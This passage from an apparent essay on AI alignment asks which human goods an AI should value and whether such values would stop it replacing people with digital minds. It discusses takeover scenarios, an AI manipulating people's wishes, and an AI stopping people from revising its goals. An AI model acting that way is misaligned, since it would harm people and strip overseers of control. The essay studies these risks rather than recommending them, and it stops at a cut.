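The test can also make a good look less valuable than it is. Moore thought that a whole could be worth more than the sum of its parts, so something might greatly improve a life but be worth nothing alone. Self-determination is especially hard to isolate because it consists partly of choices taking effect, and without those effects there is nothing left to judge. Locke's locked room avoids this problem by removing only a choice that the man would never have made, but being able to leave a room is a small part of running one's life.

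Suffering and joy do well on this test partly because they are easy to separate from their effects. The surgeon's drug, for example, removed the effects of the agony but not the agony itself. The test is therefore good evidence that suffering and joy matter in themselves, but only weak evidence that the other three don't.

### What people say they would choose

In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues collected 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics, and asked Americans to choose between them. Each respondent made 30 imaginary choices, marking which option they preferred and how strongly. One choice might be between slightly better health over the next four years and somewhat more freedom. A computer picked the aspects and the sizes of the differences at random, so the researchers could pool the answers and estimate how much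 each aspect influenced people's choices.

The main results come from 4,608 people who took the survey online in December 2011. They were more likely than other Americans to be married, white and college-educated. The table lists the aspects closest to the five goods, with each one's weight and its rank among the 108 aspects that could apply either to the respondent alone or to everyone. A weight of 0.42 means that making Option 2 much better on that aspect, instead of Option 1, moved the average answer towards Option 2 by 42% of the scale.

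| Aspect | Choosing for oneself | Voting on a policy for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.42 (3rd) | 0.29 (6th) |
| Having many options and the freedom to choose | 0.32 (9th) | 0.35 (1st) |
| Enjoying life | 0.29 (19th) | 0.24 (17th) |
| Freedom from pain | 0.24 (49th) | 0.26 (10th) |
| Physical comfort | 0.23 (54th) | 0.12 (88th) |
| A life full of beautiful memories | 0.23 (55th) | 0.11 (90th) |
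| Pleasure | 0.20 (73rd) | 0.19 (43rd) |

The overall well-being of the respondent and her family came first in personal choices, at 0.46. Health and freedom rank clearly ahead of comfort, memories and freedom from pain, which are too close together for their order to mean anything. Freedom from pain rises to tenth in the policy votes mainly because most other weights fall. Beautiful memories are a poor stand-in for all the information in a mind, which nothing on the list really covers.

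The survey was not designed to separate ends from means, but it resembles an isolation test given to many people, because it asked them to assume that anything not mentioned stayed the same. Financial security ranked sixth in personal choices, with a weight of 0.34, ahead of freedom, enjoyment and the absence of pain. Few people want money for its own sake, so respondents were probably still thinking of what it would do for them. Health may have ranked high largely for the same reason.

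The weights also apply only to modest changes in people's present lives. Someone who is rarely in pain may not give up much to have a little less of it, but may give up almost anything to escape torture. Similarly, the chance of a long life ranked only 37th, but this does not show that people hardly mind dying.

Social status and power over other people received negative weights, although much other research suggests that people value status highly. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that people described the preferences they would like to have, and suggest that such considered preferences may even be a better guide to welfare than the ones people act on.

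### What philosophers believe

Bourget and Chalmers, in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report the results of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which they sent to 7,685 academic philosophers and 1,785 completed. Asked whether they would enter the experience machine, 77% of respondents said no and 13% said yes. On well-being, an objective list was the most popular answer, ahead of desire theories and hedonism.

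The philosophers were less united on whether copying the information in a mind would preserve the person. Asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds someone out of new matter, 35% thought the person would survive, 40% thought he would die, and the rest gave some other answer. More chose death than survival when asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. Yet 44% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity, which suggests that some of them doubt whether a replica continues the psychology in the right way. If those who chose death for emulation are right, even a perfect copy of the information would not be enough to keep someone alive.

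The questions on well-being and emulation went to a random sixth of the respondents and to anyone who volunteered to answer more questions, so philosophers with a special interest in these topics may be overrepresented. The survey also left out non-Western traditions. Hedonists point out that people can refuse the experience machine for reasons other than their own good.

Neither survey can prove what is good. Philosophers' agreement would be better evidence if they had reached it independently, but many of them have read the same books, and Bourget and Chalmers do not claim that philosophy tends towards the truth. Public preferences matter more directly if a person's own desires determine what is good for her, as desire theories hold, but an average over 4,608 Americans could still be wrong about almost any one of them. An AI that cared about these goods out of deference could also use such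 surveys, though it would do better to ask the person it is dealing with.

The most defensible view is that joy and freedom from suffering matter in themselves, that self-determination probably does too, and that health and the information in a mind matter mainly for what they make possible. But building an AI that pursued only the first three would be dangerous.

### What happens to a good that the AI's goal leaves out

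Suppose designers left health out of an AI's goals because they expected the AI to keep people healthy as a means to joy. The AI would stop keeping people healthy once it found a way to produce more joy without bodies.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. Because resources are limited, increasing one feature eventually means reducing another. The person gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of the features, and the robot keeps improving its score on that goal.

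If the robot eventually settles on a final state, every feature omitted from its goal will be at its lowest possible level, even if the robot has no hostility towards what it takes away. If any omitted feature were above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by taking a little from it and adding a little to a feature in its goal, so it would not yet have settled.

This alone does not show that the person ends up badly off, since she might lose something she hardly cared about and gain a lot of what she wanted most. A second theorem gives conditions under which her well-being falls below any given level. At least one omitted feature must be able to fall low enough, and pushing the world too far in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable. Under some technical assumptions, diminishing returns satisfy the second condition, because extra units of the mentioned features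 eventually stop making up for the loss of the others.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the system's goal includes only the first two. Total value rises at first and later falls below where it started. An AI's early success is therefore poor evidence that its goal includes everything important.

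How much an omission costs depends on how the goods combine. Suppose an AI has ten units of resources to divide among the five goods, and good *i* receives *xᵢ* units. If value is the sum of the square roots, the best division gives two units to each:

√*x*₁ + √*x*₂ + √*x*₃ + √*x*₄ + √*x*₅ = 5√2 ≈ 7.07

An AI that leaves out one good will give the other four 2.5 units each, which lowers value by about 11%, to 4√2.5 ≈ 6.32. If value is instead the product of the five amounts, leaving out one good lowers it from 2⁵ = 32 to 2.5⁴ × 0 = 0.

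| What the AI aims at | How it divides the ten units | Sum of square roots | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five goods | 2 each | 7.07 | 32 |
| Four of them | 2.5 each, and 0 for the fifth | 6.32 | 0 |
| Four, after guaranteeing the fifth one unit | 2.25 each, and 1 for the fifth | 7.00 | 25.6 |
| Only one | 10 for that one | 3.16 | 0 |

In the first formula, plenty of one good can make up for having none of another. In the second, each good is worthless without the rest. On Parfit's compromise, for example, joy might be worthless if there were nothing left worth enjoying.

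Even if health is only a means, it can behave like a factor in the product, because as long as people cannot live without their bodies, no health means no joy and no self-determination. So a good isn't safe to leave out just because it is instrumental. That depends on whether the AI could replace it with something that served the same purpose, and whether the people concerned would agree that it did.

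If an AI kills everyone, health, mind, joy and self-determination fall to zero and stay there. But suffering could make life far worse than not existing, as in the outcomes that Sotala and Gloor fear, so freedom from suffering may be the most dangerous of the five to leave out of an AI's values.

Including every good that could possibly be terminal is risky, because wrongly including one loses nearly as much value as wrongly leaving one out. If the fifth good is worthless and an AI gives it two units, the sum of square roots for the other four is only 4√2 ≈ 5.66, when it could have been 6.32. That is a loss of 0.67, compared with 0.75 for wrongly leaving a good out. Guaranteeing the fifth good a single unit is safer, since this loses only 0.07 if the good is real and 0.32 if it isn't. People should also be able to waive the guarantee, or an AI would use it to keep someone like Ms B on her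 ventilator.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every feature its goal omits at its present level, so that any improvement in its score is a real gain for the person. They accept that this is hard when nobody can list all the features. The second is for the person to keep revising the goal so that it always includes what she cares about most at the time. This reliably helps her only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for her to react. A superintelligence might change the world much too fast for that, and the remedy also fails if the AI stops her from revising its goal.

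### Whether value is fragile

Yudkowsky has long argued that value is fragile. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes his claim that a future not shaped in detail by human morals would contain almost nothing of worth. Yudkowsky thinks there is more than one value whose loss alone would be enough to cause this, but he does not claim this of every value. His examples are consciousness, contact with reality, and the boredom that would stop an AI from replaying one perfect experience for ever. In terms of the ten units, he thinks at least some goods multiply the rest.

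Carlsmith examines a general argument for this, which researchers call extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it. Two goals can agree closely in ordinary cases because those cases cover a small range. An AI that pursues one goal to the limit searches a far larger range of possible worlds, where the two may disagree. The world that scores highest on a slightly wrong goal may then be no better, judged by the right goal, than a world picked at random. Almost any random arrangement of matter contains nothing that people care about, so such a world would have hardly any value.

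Carlsmith points out that the argument is plausible but incomplete, because it doesn't explain when and why the two goals should diverge. He also cites Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, objecting that Yudkowsky's examples are very particular ways for a goal to be slightly different. Removing consciousness, for instance, is a large change, since without it nobody would feel joy or anything else. The example of removing boredom is much less convincing, because endlessly repeated joy would still be worth something.

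Carlsmith then applies the argument to human beings. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or with life in an experience machine. Ordinary utilitarians resemble negative utilitarians in most respects, but with unlimited power one group would fill the universe with bliss and the other might empty it. If every small difference in values ruined the future, most people would find each other's ideal worlds nearly worthless. Carlsmith leaves open how fragile value is, though he thinks a great many people would produce a far better future than an AI whose only goal was paperclips. If he is right, the future can go well despite some differences in values, and it is important to know which ones.

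A more practical reply is that nobody has to list every good. *Constitutional AI Alignment*, a 2026 essay, agrees with Yudkowsky that an AI needs to understand an entire human morality, but argues that a language model has already learned one, in many cultural versions, from the enormous amount of human writing in its training data. A short instruction could then point to this knowledge, and the essay reports that even asking a model to be as harmless and ethical as possible works surprisingly well. Unlike a fixed list, such an instruction could cover goods that its writers forgot to mention. Whether the model would care about what it understands is a separate problem.

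Human writing also contains the dispute between hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists. According to the essay, a capable model will eventually run into any contradictions in its instructions and will have some freedom in how to resolve them. An AI instructed to do what is good for people might therefore have to decide whether the mountaineer needs to climb a real mountain or only to have the experience of climbing one.

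## Whether valuing these goods protects the people who have them

An AI might conclude that someone should climb a real mountain and still see no reason for the mountaineer to be the one who does. If it values joy, health or freedom wherever they occur, it will compare how she uses her matter and energy to how another mind could use them. Replaceability is the view that nothing is lost when a being that has some good dies and another with as much of it takes its place. An AI that accepted this view could value everything people value and still use people as raw material.

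### Joy per unit of matter

Total utilitarianism tells an agent to maximise the sum of everyone's well-being. Carlsmith points out in *Being nicer than Clippy* that a utilitarian with enough power would kill everyone to turn their atoms into hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible), just as an AI that wanted only paperclips would kill everyone to make paperclips. The result would be the same if the utilitarian maximised something other than pleasure.

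*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) explains how large the difference in efficiency could be. It uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being (Nozick's older term was "utility monster"). A mind that ran on a computer would not need a house or a doctor, and could be copied within moments. Its designers could leave out the boredom and tolerance that dull human pleasures, and could make its pleasures as intense as our worst pains. Evolution probably did little to favor pleasures that intense in us, since an animal can lose its whole future in a few moments in a fire, but no single meal gains it nearly as much.

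Choosing a different theory of well-being doesn't remove the difficulty. If well-being consists of satisfied desires, designers could give a digital mind desires that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as wanting at least fourteen stars to exist. Some desire theorists exclude unreasonable desires, but a digital mind could also want love and knowledge, and get both in a virtual world using few resources. If an objective-list theory is right, a digital mind could have deeper friendships and greater achievements than any human.

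Shulman and Bostrom assume that digital minds can be conscious, which Searle would have denied.

### A hundred minds on a hundred watts

A person who eats about 2,000 kilocalories a day runs on roughly 100 watts. Suppose that an equally happy digital mind could run on one watt. The woman whose remaining life is worth 90 units to her could then be replaced by a hundred minds whose lives were worth 90 units each, or 9,000 in total. Shulman and Bostrom give a similar illustration, in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to 1.

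Let *W* be the value of the rest of her life, *n* the number of minds that could run on her energy, and *E* any extra value in keeping her that the replacements would not have. An AI that adds up value will keep her only if

*W* + *E* > *nW*, or *E* > (*n* − 1)*W*

In this example, *E* has to be more than 99 × 90 = 8,910. The example favors her because it counts only the energy in her food. About 22 million watts of sunlight reach Earth for each living person. If the AI could use her share as well, *E* would have to be nearly two billion.

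Better computers would raise *n*, so no fixed *E* is safe forever. An AI could still be safe if it gave little or no weight to minds that do not exist yet, or if something forbade it to make the exchange at all.

### Whether the exchange is worse for anyone

According to person-affecting views, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". Killing the woman is worse for her, but leaving the hundred minds uncreated is not worse for them, because they never exist. The *nW* in the inequality therefore becomes zero, and she is safe without any extra value.

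The strict version of this view gives us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people who have not been born, an implication most people reject. It would also protect only the people who exist when the AI makes its decision. If the AI's choice affected which people were born later, none of them could complain that it had made them worse off.

One could instead give existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else. If the AI multiplied the woman's well-being by *k*, it would keep her when *kW* > *nW*, so *k* would have to be more than 100. Most people who favour their own generation probably don't favour it by that much. Even a weight of a million would be too small against 22 million minds.

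Existing people who have become emulations would pose a further problem. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. One emulation could then use a great deal of energy to live through thousands of years in a single calendar year. A person-affecting AI would count all those years as a benefit to her because she already exists, and it might let people with bodies starve to provide them.

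### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. His example is someone who happily destroys a fine statue so that a slightly better one can be made. Cohen thought this person treats the first statue as a mere container for beauty. An AI that killed the woman to make room for happier minds would likewise be treating her as a container for joy.

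This gives her extra value, but perhaps not enough to protect her. Cohen's bias is not absolute, as a review of his collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* notes. Someone who refuses to trade a statue for a slightly better one might still trade it for a hundred that are just as good.

Some philosophers also doubt that Cohen's examples support him. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, observes that someone who only wants the best outcome can explain many of them by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) argues that ordinary theories of value fit Cohen's cases equally well, but it offers a new case that favours his view for those who share his attitude. Historical significance would protect most people poorly, since few have much of it and an AI might think that keeping good records was enough.

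Nebel (2022), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, agrees with Cohen that we should care about valuable things and not only about the value in them, but denies that this alone makes replacement wrong. Someone who values Princess Diana's dresses for their own sake may have little to regret if they lose one while acquiring another. Pleasure is an even clearer exception, because nobody has a reason to hold on to one pleasant sensation when a better one is available. An AI could therefore be as committed as Cohen to preserving statues and still be willing to replace the joy people feel now with greater joy.

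Another philosopher, Samuel Scheffler, thinks our reason for keeping things comes from our attachment to them. As Nebel explains his view, we can become attached only to what we are acquainted with, and nobody can be acquainted with a replacement that does not exist yet. This fits the way parents feel about their children, whom they would not exchange for happier ones. But Scheffler does not think anyone has to value every valuable thing, so an AI with no attachment to people would have no reason of this kind to spare them.

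Nebel suggests that we should protect valuable beings for whom things can be good or bad, because we have reason to care about their good. This reason applies to the woman but not to the statue, since nothing is good or bad for a statue. The explanation then depends on why the woman's good matters.

### The person and what is good for her

In *A Right of Self-Termination?* (1999), the philosopher David Velleman recalls a colleague waving a cigarette as he defended his right to live and die smoking. Velleman, who was beginning a year of chemotherapy, was outraged. He argues that it is a mistake to treat a life as something to give up once its benefits no longer outweigh its burdens.

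Velleman distinguishes what is good for a person from the value of the person. The lecture slides *Velleman on Suicide* illustrate this with a woman called Ayesha and her car. What is good for the car matters only if Ayesha has a use for the car, and what is good for Ayesha matters only if she herself matters. Velleman drew on Stephen Darwall, who argued that a person's good is what someone who cared about her would want for her sake.

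If they are right, the woman's joy was worth producing because she mattered, and an AI that destroyed her to produce more joy would have its priorities backwards. The joy of the hundred minds would be worth producing for their sakes, but the AI cannot act for their sakes before they exist. This argument resembles Kant's contrast between dignity and price, and it explains what defenders of person-affecting views merely assert. Velleman concludes that weighing benefits against burdens cannot settle a decision in which the value of the person is at stake.

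Pomona College's *Senior Literature Review Fall 2018* (2018) questions a step Velleman takes from Darwall. Someone who wants a green thing also wants a coloured thing, but this is not a second desire, because green is a colour. In the same way, caring about a person might just be wanting her life to go well. If so, the argument has not shown that she has a value separate from her well-being. The review acknowledges that Velleman's later arguments about dignity may fill this gap.

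His view could also lead an AI to protect people against their will. He uses it to argue against ending one's own life because its burdens have become too great, so an AI that agreed with him might refuse to let someone like Ms B turn off her ventilator. The AI would need to respect her decisions as well as hold his view.

### Rights and boundaries

If the woman has a right not to be killed, the AI may not trade her life for a hundred others, even if those lives are worth more in total. Carlsmith defends a similar attitude, which he calls niceness. A nice agent gives some weight to what others want simply because they want it, and leaves alone what is properly theirs.

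He imagines kind, law-abiding people whose one peculiarity is that they spend their money on making paperclips, which fill their garages and living rooms. A liberal society would leave them alone, whereas a strict utilitarian would regret the wasted metal and floor space. An AI with liberal attitudes would likewise leave people's bodies and homes alone, even if it could put them to much better use.

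Carlsmith distinguishes an AI that kills people and takes their things from one that competes for distant galaxies, which belong to nobody. He thinks turning every spare galaxy into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, but not the same kind of wrong.

Many people who believe in rights think that rights can be overridden when enough is at stake. Carlsmith notes that this brings the original problem back, because an AI could offer enough hedonium to exceed any limit. Suppose the right can be overridden when doing so would bring about a million happy lives. Creating the hundred minds would then not justify killing the woman, but creating the 22 million that could run on her share of the sunlight would. Someone who holds this view could answer that only *saving* a million lives, not creating them, would justify killing her. That is a reasonable answer, but it relies on the person-affecting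 idea that nobody loses by never existing.

It is also unclear what belongs to whom. Carlsmith admits these questions are difficult and asks, for example, whether wild animals have a right to their territory. Nobody owns the Sun, so people would be safe only if their rights included a claim to sunlight.

### Taking the side of human beings

Bernard Williams (2006) argues in *The Human Prejudice* that it makes no sense to ask how important human beings are to the universe, since the universe has no point of view. They are important to us, and we need no further reason to treat them differently from other creatures. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how clever or self-aware they are.

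Peter Singer, Williams's main opponent, thinks that killing a person is more serious than killing most animals because of mental powers such as self-awareness and rationality, and that we should judge each individual by the powers it has. This principle is humane when it leads people to treat animals better. But if mental powers give people their special protection, a super-beneficiary with greater powers could have a stronger claim to it. *It's OK to be biased towards humans*, an essay on an internet forum, warns against making people's worth depend on any quality that a machine could have more of, and being human is not such a quality.

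The obvious objection to favouring human beings is that racists also favour their own group. Williams replies that few racists have thought race alone justified treating someone badly. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about the person's intelligence or morals. People who favour human beings do not seem to rely on such claims. Williams accepts that this does not prove the preference is innocent, since it might only show how deep the prejudice is. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends him against Julian Savulescu, who objects that species membership is arbitrary and that favouring one's own species is more like racism than Williams allows.

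Williams's view has a more serious limitation here. *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), published by Speaking of Research, cites his view that a hostile alien invasion would leave only one question to ask, "Which side are you on?" Human beings can answer that easily, but an AI is not one of us. Williams may give people a good reason to build an AI that takes their side, but he doesn't give the AI a reason to do so. Designers would have to make it partial to people, as a lawyer is partial to her client, and it would have to stay partial even after noticing that it belongs to a different group.

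### Once the new minds exist

The hundred minds discussed so far do not exist. If somebody creates them, they will have interests of their own, and several of these defences will become weaker.

| The AI's principle | Before the hundred minds exist | After they exist |
|---|---|---|
| Add up everyone's well-being | Replace her | Give them her energy |
| Count only effects on existing people | Keep her | Give them her energy |
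| Favour existing things of value | Keep her, unless the gain is large | Unclear, since they now exist too |
| Value persons before their well-being | Keep her | Unclear, since each of them matters too |
| Respect rights | Keep her, unless enough is at stake | Take nothing from her by force, but perhaps let them outbid her |
| Take the side of human beings | Keep her | Keep her |

The third principle could even work against people. Nebel imagines All Souls, an Oxford college that Cohen loved, becoming a Christian rock label. As long as the label had some value, Cohen's principle would give us a reason to keep it, but none to bring back the college. By the same reasoning, an AI that had already replaced humanity would have a reason to preserve the replacements.

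Rights and fair treatment may not be enough either. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI. To continue the example, suppose eight billion people share 800 billion watts, or 100 watts each, which is what a person needs. If 792 billion digital minds then join the population, the AI could attack no one, give everyone an equal share, and still leave each person with one watt. That is enough for a digital mind but only a hundredth of what a person needs. Digital minds could also outvote people and accept wages too low for a human to live on.

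The best answer is probably to limit how fast anyone can create new minds. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would surely restrict this, if only because no welfare system could support so many children. Since people would accept such a limit for themselves, applying it to digital minds would not discriminate against them. But the limit has to be in place before someone creates digital minds in large numbers, because afterwards every mind over the limit would have a claim to go on living.

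### The case for worthier successors

Some people think humanity should not try to hold on to its place. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on their book's website, Soares and Yudkowsky quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all, and called it arrogant to think that our form should be the one that lives ever after. They also quote a report that Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life.

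The case for successors is stronger than either remark suggests. Every generation gives way to the next, and few of us wish that an earlier species of hominid had kept the planet. Our successors might be free of disease and cruelty. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a digital mind could begin life with extensive moral knowledge and a perfect motive to act on it, whereas every human adult has done wrong. If such minds would be happier than us, understand more and treat each other better, it is hard to say why a world full of them would be worse than ours. Many people who value the creation of good lives would regard failing to create such minds as a catastrophe.

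This is a good argument for wanting such minds to exist, but it does not show that they should take our place by force. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander says he would be more willing to leave the future to AIs only if they were conscious, and that it would also help if they were separate individuals with something like art, philosophy and curiosity. He then imagines aliens with hopes and dreams like ours and more advanced technology, whose fleet is on its way to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. He bets that even Page would want humanity to win.

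He thinks that the aliens' willingness to kill us would show that they were less superior than they believed. A consistent utilitarian could reply that killing us would be right if the aliens would be much happier with our planet. But anyone who accepts this must also accept that the AI should kill the woman and her children to run a few hundred happier minds. Most people who welcome successors probably imagine something gentler than killing.

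Soares and Yudkowsky share much of the sympathy behind the case for successors. They care about minds nothing like ours, and hope that humanity will one day create some that surpass it. They think this is compatible with keeping present people alive, because alien civilisations and our descendants could live alongside each other, and we could take the time to learn how to make minds that would be glad to share.

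They also expect that a superintelligence built in a hurry would be a poor successor. They argue that most possible minds would not care whether other minds flourished. In a parable by Soares, an AI burns humanity and several young alien civilisations for fuel, and fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that nobody is there to watch. This is a prediction, and an AI that had learned from human writing might have more in common with us. Their other argument does not depend on this prediction, because even the best successors would not need the particular atoms people are made of.

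### How to share the resources

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing future resources: all to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A total utilitarian would think the third division about 99.99% as good as the second. Ordinary people might think it more than 90% as good as the first, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. Even 0.01% of the Sun's output is about 220,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

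Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest some minimum shares. They think the case for each is plausible, but weaker than the case for the one before:

- Everyone should have access to at least a fantastically good life.
- Everyone should have at least one quadrillionth (10⁻¹⁵) of the resources in the accessible universe, if no aliens have a claim to them.
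- The humans alive at the time should together control a significant fraction, such as 10%.

Carlsmith cites Toby Ord's estimate of about twenty billion reachable galaxies. If each has a hundred billion stars, a quadrillionth of the total is two million stars. Giving that many to each of eight billion people would take only 0.0008% of the total, which fits easily into the 0.01% share. The 10% share is a thousand times larger than the 0.01% share, and a total utilitarian would find it much harder to accept. Bostrom and Shulman also want people to help animals and to give great weight to preventing severe suffering.

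The compromise makes sense for people who are unsure which moral theory is right, or who need the cooperation of those who disagree with them. An AI that was certain that only total well-being mattered, and was stronger than everyone else, would have neither reason to compromise. It would prefer 100% to 99.99%, so it would take the remaining 0.01% as soon as it could.

Shulman and Bostrom recognise that such an agreement would be harder to keep than to describe. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it and would design later minds to do the same. Some would object that it is wrong to engineer a mind's wishes so that it consents to having less. Shulman and Bostrom reply that whoever builds a digital mind has to give it some preferences, and might as well choose ones with good results. That is a fair reply, but it means people would keep their share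 only if designers could reliably make an AI want people to have it.

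## Whether an AI would hold these values

An agreement that reserves a share of the universe for people protects them only as long as the AI wants to keep it. An AI might come to want this in three ways. Its designers could make it value the five goods as ends. They could make it defer to people, so that it wants these goods for people because people want them. Or they could train it on human writing and hope that it picks up human concerns.

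### What happens when people's wishes change

These ways of caring may look alike on an ordinary day, when people want to be healthy, comfortable and free. They lead to different actions when people's wishes change or conflict, or when someone tampers with those wishes.

| How the AI came to care | People change their minds | Their wishes conflict | Someone manipulates their wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
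| It values the goods directly | It protects the same things as before, even against their will | It compares how much good each side would gain | It is unaffected, but may do the manipulating itself if that increases the good |
| It defers to people | It changes with them | It needs a rule for combining wishes | It follows the new wishes, unless it counts only wishes that people formed freely |
| It learned from human text | It may keep the attitudes of the people who wrote the text | It may favour different sides in different settings | It is hard to predict, and people may manipulate the AI too |

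The most serious weakness of deference is that it leaves room for manipulation. An AI whose only goal is to fulfill people's wishes could make that easier by changing the wishes. It might persuade people to want very little, or to volunteer as raw material. The AI could be required to respect only the wishes people would have had without its interference. Someone would then have to decide which kinds of influence count as interference, because an AI that talks to everyone every day influences all their wishes.

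If an AI valued people directly, nobody could talk it out of protecting them, but this would also make its mistakes impossible to correct by argument. If its designers gave it the wrong idea of health, for example, it would go on imposing that idea after everyone had objected.

In its January 2026 constitution, which describes how it wants its Claude models to think and behave, Anthropic asks Claude to care about users' long-term well-being and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean towards their autonomy, so it should help a mountaineer plan a dangerous climb. Anthropic hopes that Claude will hold good values of its own, but for now it wants Claude to give a higher priority to not undermining human oversight.

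The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec are closer to pure deference. The assistant may point out that a request seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, but should then respect the user's decision. It should not adopt additional goals, including its own survival, as ends in themselves. Both documents state what the developers want, and a model could fail to meet either.

### Wishes about things people cannot understand

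Deferring to people also becomes difficult when an AI has options they could never have thought of. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer approaches this problem by imagining humans who serve ants.

In one story, the humans do only what ants can understand. They build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters, but never study disease, so they can do nothing when the ants start dying. In another, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the ants, and some of the ants get eaten. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

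Stricter rules also have drawbacks. Humans who may take only actions that ants would recognise can lead an infected ant away from its colony, but cannot develop a drug against the fungus killing it. Other humans try to work out what ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. Their council decides, after much controversy, that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that any form of alignment would be completely satisfactory if an AI were as far above us as we are above ants.

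His examples give good reason to doubt that deference could guide a superintelligence in deciding what to do with a galaxy, but less reason to think that deference would fail to protect people's lives. We understand what it would mean for an AI to take our bodies apart or put out the Sun, and nearly everyone already objects, so an AI would not need a council to discover this. It would have more trouble with an unfamiliar treatment that prevented death but changed people in ways they could not understand, though it could at least let them refuse.

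### Human well-being as the only goal

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, argues that the only safe terminal goal to give an AI is the collective well-being of all human beings. If the AI also wanted something else for its own sake, it would disagree with us in some situations, and it might then be strong enough to win.

Such an AI would care about other things only because people do. Dearnaley compares it to a parent who is kind to goldfish because their child loves them. If the child comes to prefer cats, the parent no longer has a reason to look after the goldfish. The AI would likewise look after animals for as long as people cared about them, and it would value its own survival only as a way of serving people. Dearnaley thinks moral concern evolved because it helps social creatures live with possible allies, and that it would be a mistake to offer an alliance to something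 we could instead build to want nothing for itself.

A critic in the same exchange replied that concern for every being that can feel is part of his values, not a passing taste like a preference for goldfish. If an AI piloting a starship found an inhabited planet, he would want the AI to care about the inhabitants for their own sake.

Dearnaley answered with a much less pleasant discovery. The starship meets 10³³ aliens who live as software and want directions to Earth, so that they can strip it for materials and make its 10¹⁰ people extinct. If the AI adds up everyone's interests and gives each alien a weight of *w*, compared with 1 for a human, the aliens win when

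10³³ × *w* > 10¹⁰, or *w* > 10⁻²³

Almost any concern for the aliens would therefore doom humanity. Dearnaley would want the AI to stop caring about them and destroy itself before they could learn where Earth is.

The arithmetic is correct, but adding up is the problem, as it was with the hundred minds that could run on one woman's energy. An AI could care about the aliens for their own sake and still refuse to help them commit murder. An AI that cared about other beings only because people did would have no objection to the suffering of animals if people stopped caring about them, or to the suffering of the digital minds that worked for people if people never started caring about them.

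Another critic objected that human values conflict with one another and include ambition, tribal loyalty and a taste for dominance, so copying them into an AI would not make it safe. Dearnaley agrees that an AI should not have human motives. He thinks it should want people to survive without wanting to survive itself. To handle the conflicts, he would have the AI rely on the values that nearly everyone shares because of our common evolution, and treat the rest as undecided. That would leave many political questions open, but almost everyone agrees that a machine should not take people apart.

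Dearnaley's goal still needs two clarifications before it would protect the people now alive. "All human beings" might include future ones, in which case the AI could replace us with people who were easier to make happy. "Well-being" might also differ from what people want. Dearnaley describes an aligned AI as both ranking outcomes the way people do and valuing their well-being. But Ms B wanted her ventilator switched off, and if she would have been better off staying on it, an AI could not have both shared her ranking and put her well-being first.

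### How little care would be enough

An AI might care about people without making them its only goal, or even an important one. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. But he objects to treating that outcome as nearly certain, because an AI that cared about people even very slightly might choose to spare them.

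He defines kindness as the share of its resources that an agent would spend helping whatever weak creatures happen to exist get what they want. He is confident that humanity would spend much more than a millionth. He thinks Soares and Yudkowsky are about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth.

The table applies these shares to the Sun's output, divided among eight billion people.

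| Share of the Sun's output | Compared with the sunlight Earth receives | Power per person |
|---|---|---|
| A millionth | 2,200 times as much | 48 gigawatts |
| A billionth | 2.2 times as much | 48 megawatts |
| A trillionth | 0.2% as much | 48 kilowatts |

If the AI left people a billionth of the Sun's output, Earth would stay as bright as it is now. A trillionth would leave the planet dark and frozen, but it would still provide 48 kilowatts per person, 480 times what a human body runs on, so the AI could keep everyone alive in well-insulated habitats. A trillionth of all the stars the AI might eventually reach would be about two billion stars. But the AI would have to start giving up this energy early, when it had only one star and was in the greatest hurry.

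Christiano is right that an AI would need very little kindness to let humans survive, but people dispute how likely an AI is to have even that much.

### What human kindness is evidence of

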